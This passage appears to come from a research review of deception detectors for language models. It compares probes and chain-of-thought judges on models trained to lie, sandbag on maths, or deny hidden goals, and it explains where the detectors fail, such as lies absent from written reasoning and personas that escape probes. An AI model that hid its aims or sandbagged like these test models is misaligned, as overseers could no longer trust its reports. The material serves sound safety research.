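One reason for such failures is that a probe can learn something that accompanies honesty in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe trained on DolusChat by asking Llama 3.3 70B simple questions with a formatting instruction, such as "What is 7+6?" with the answer in square brackets. They compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The probe's AUROC was 0.03, meaning it almost always scored the wrong answer as more truthful. Chat training teaches models both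 to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe can easily detect one in place of the other.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding training examples in which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. Their probe scored 1.00 on the same test, as expected, since the added examples were designed to separate truth from obedience. A more informative result is that it scored 0.98 at separating true from false answers given under the same role-play prompt, compared with 0.90 for the DolusChat probe. The improvement came from the choice of examples to label, since the DolusChat probe already had far more labels.

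### Could an unsupervised probe replace the detector?

Cundy and Gleave trained their main probe on about 3,000 labelled pairs and used another 325 to set the cut-off. Anyone who reads the assistant's instructions can label these DolusChat responses, because a response counts as deceptive if it contradicts them. FAR.AI acknowledges that a monitor reading the text would outperform the probe here. The experiments therefore show how to make good use of scarce reviewers, but they don't test the probe on questions that reviewers can't answer.

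None of these studies used an unsupervised probe as the detector, though doing so would be simple in principle. A developer could turn each response into a contrast pair by adding the question "Did you answer truthfully?" followed by each possible answer, then run CCS or contrast-pair PCA. The second step of SOLiD would then need no labels, but the developer would still need them to determine which side of the probe means "lie" and whether the detection rate is above 90%.

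Measuring the detection rate could take more labels than training the probe. Estimating a rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 known lies. If one response in ten is a lie, finding that many takes about 4,000 reviews, more than the 3,000 needed to train the supervised probe that used fewer labels. Most responses are honest, so an unsupervised probe would also have to cope with the kind of imbalance that hurts CCS. And if instruction-following is prominent enough to mislead a probe trained with labels, it could easily mislead one trained without them.

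*Rift* (2026) reports a score that identifies the lie in every test pair without using labels. Each pair contains an honest and a deceptive answer about the same fact, so the score only has to distinguish between the two. Ordinary preference data often pairs two honest responses, and a score that can only compare would still mark one of them as the lie. The model had also been instructed to lie, and whoever gives that instruction already knows which answer is false. Unprompted lies were too rare to study at scale. Under social pressure alone, a Qwen model answered falsely on only 1 of 27 facts that it could otherwise state correctly.

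### Models with verified beliefs

The lies in DolusChat contradict something written in the prompt. A supervisor would worry more about a model that acquired a hidden aim in training and denies having it. Calling that denial a lie requires a label for what the model believes.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to build models for which such labels exist. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe this, or if it has learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

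Their own test set consists of 13 models, all based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Between them, the models have seven hidden behaviours, such as treating the user as female, inventing citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. Each model writes out its reasoning before it answers, acknowledging the behaviour in the reasoning but denying it in the answer. For example, when asked about the user's gender, one model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, then replied that it had no information.

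Cooney and colleagues checked these beliefs in two ways. They first discarded every response whose written reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But the models could have been reciting that reasoning, because they had been trained on examples of it. So the researchers also gave six of the models new tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that believed the user was female wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. The models trained to assume a gender did so in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

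### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and averages its scores over the whole answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier doesn't read activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and looks for a pattern in the output probabilities.
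- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates how likely a lie is.

In the first test, the researchers instructed 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

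The detectors were then tested on the 13 trained models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge's figures for prompted lies are its scores on the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
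| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

Part of this drop came from a poorly chosen cut-off rather than a loss of signal. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they usually scored a lie above an honest answer. But the researchers had set each cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary responses, which suited these models badly, and choosing a better one would require known lies from a model of this kind. Cut-offs are also easy to get wrong. The original Apollo study reported catching 96% of lies in one role-play test, but the figure fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the cut-off calculation.

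The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender instructions in the prompt instead of training them into the model, the Apollo probe still scored 0.50, so it doesn't detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. That probe also did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.33, when von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers under the same role-play prompt.

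The judge scored 0.82 partly because the researchers, to verify the model's beliefs, kept only lies that showed up in its written reasoning, which is what the judge reads. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and 60 of them show up in its reasoning, so the check discards the other 40. A judge that catches 50 of the 60 appears to catch 83% of lies, but it would have caught only half of the original 100 if it missed all the discarded ones.

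Reading a model's written reasoning may still be a good way to detect deception for now. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that current models reliably write down their deceptive intent when they attempt complicated deception, because they struggle to carry it out otherwise. But the judge needs written reasoning to read, and it scored only 0.53 on prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

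### What this implies for labels of belief

Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular. To label a statement a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some existing method can expose, and a probe's score on them does not reflect whether it catches any others.

The obvious shortcuts produce bad labels. One is to ask the model, but Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have any of them. Another is to treat a wrong answer under pressure as a lie if the model answers correctly without pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had a second model check a dataset built this way, it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies but only 13% of the honest answers. Mistakes in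 the key could explain this pattern, since each one can turn a correct answer into an apparent lie.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about beliefs, such as the claim that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could more plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several, where a moderate signal is enough.

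A later study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), uses belief labels only for testing. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all chosen so that the text alone is enough to determine whether the final statement is false. For example, an assistant contradicts its instructions and then says that it answered accurately. These labels are easy to produce, and the same ones work for any competent model. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect when a model was denying a hidden goal that it had, using the seven behaviours from *Did you lie?* and one new model.

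The probes reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and about 0.82 on the two gender models. This is well above the 0.75 of the earlier probes, so more varied training data and more flexible probes seem to help. However, the model's probability of admitting the lie when asked whether it had responded truthfully had the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor had found in the written reasoning, so the circularity remains.

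The new model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no such goal. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, an audit that questioned the model only as a free user would miss the goal.

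The probe failed most clearly on the model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label is wrong, because when simply asked, the model may not believe that it underperforms. A second tool for interpreting activations supported this, and the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But both checks use the model's activations, so the corrected label would depend on the same kind of method it is meant to test.
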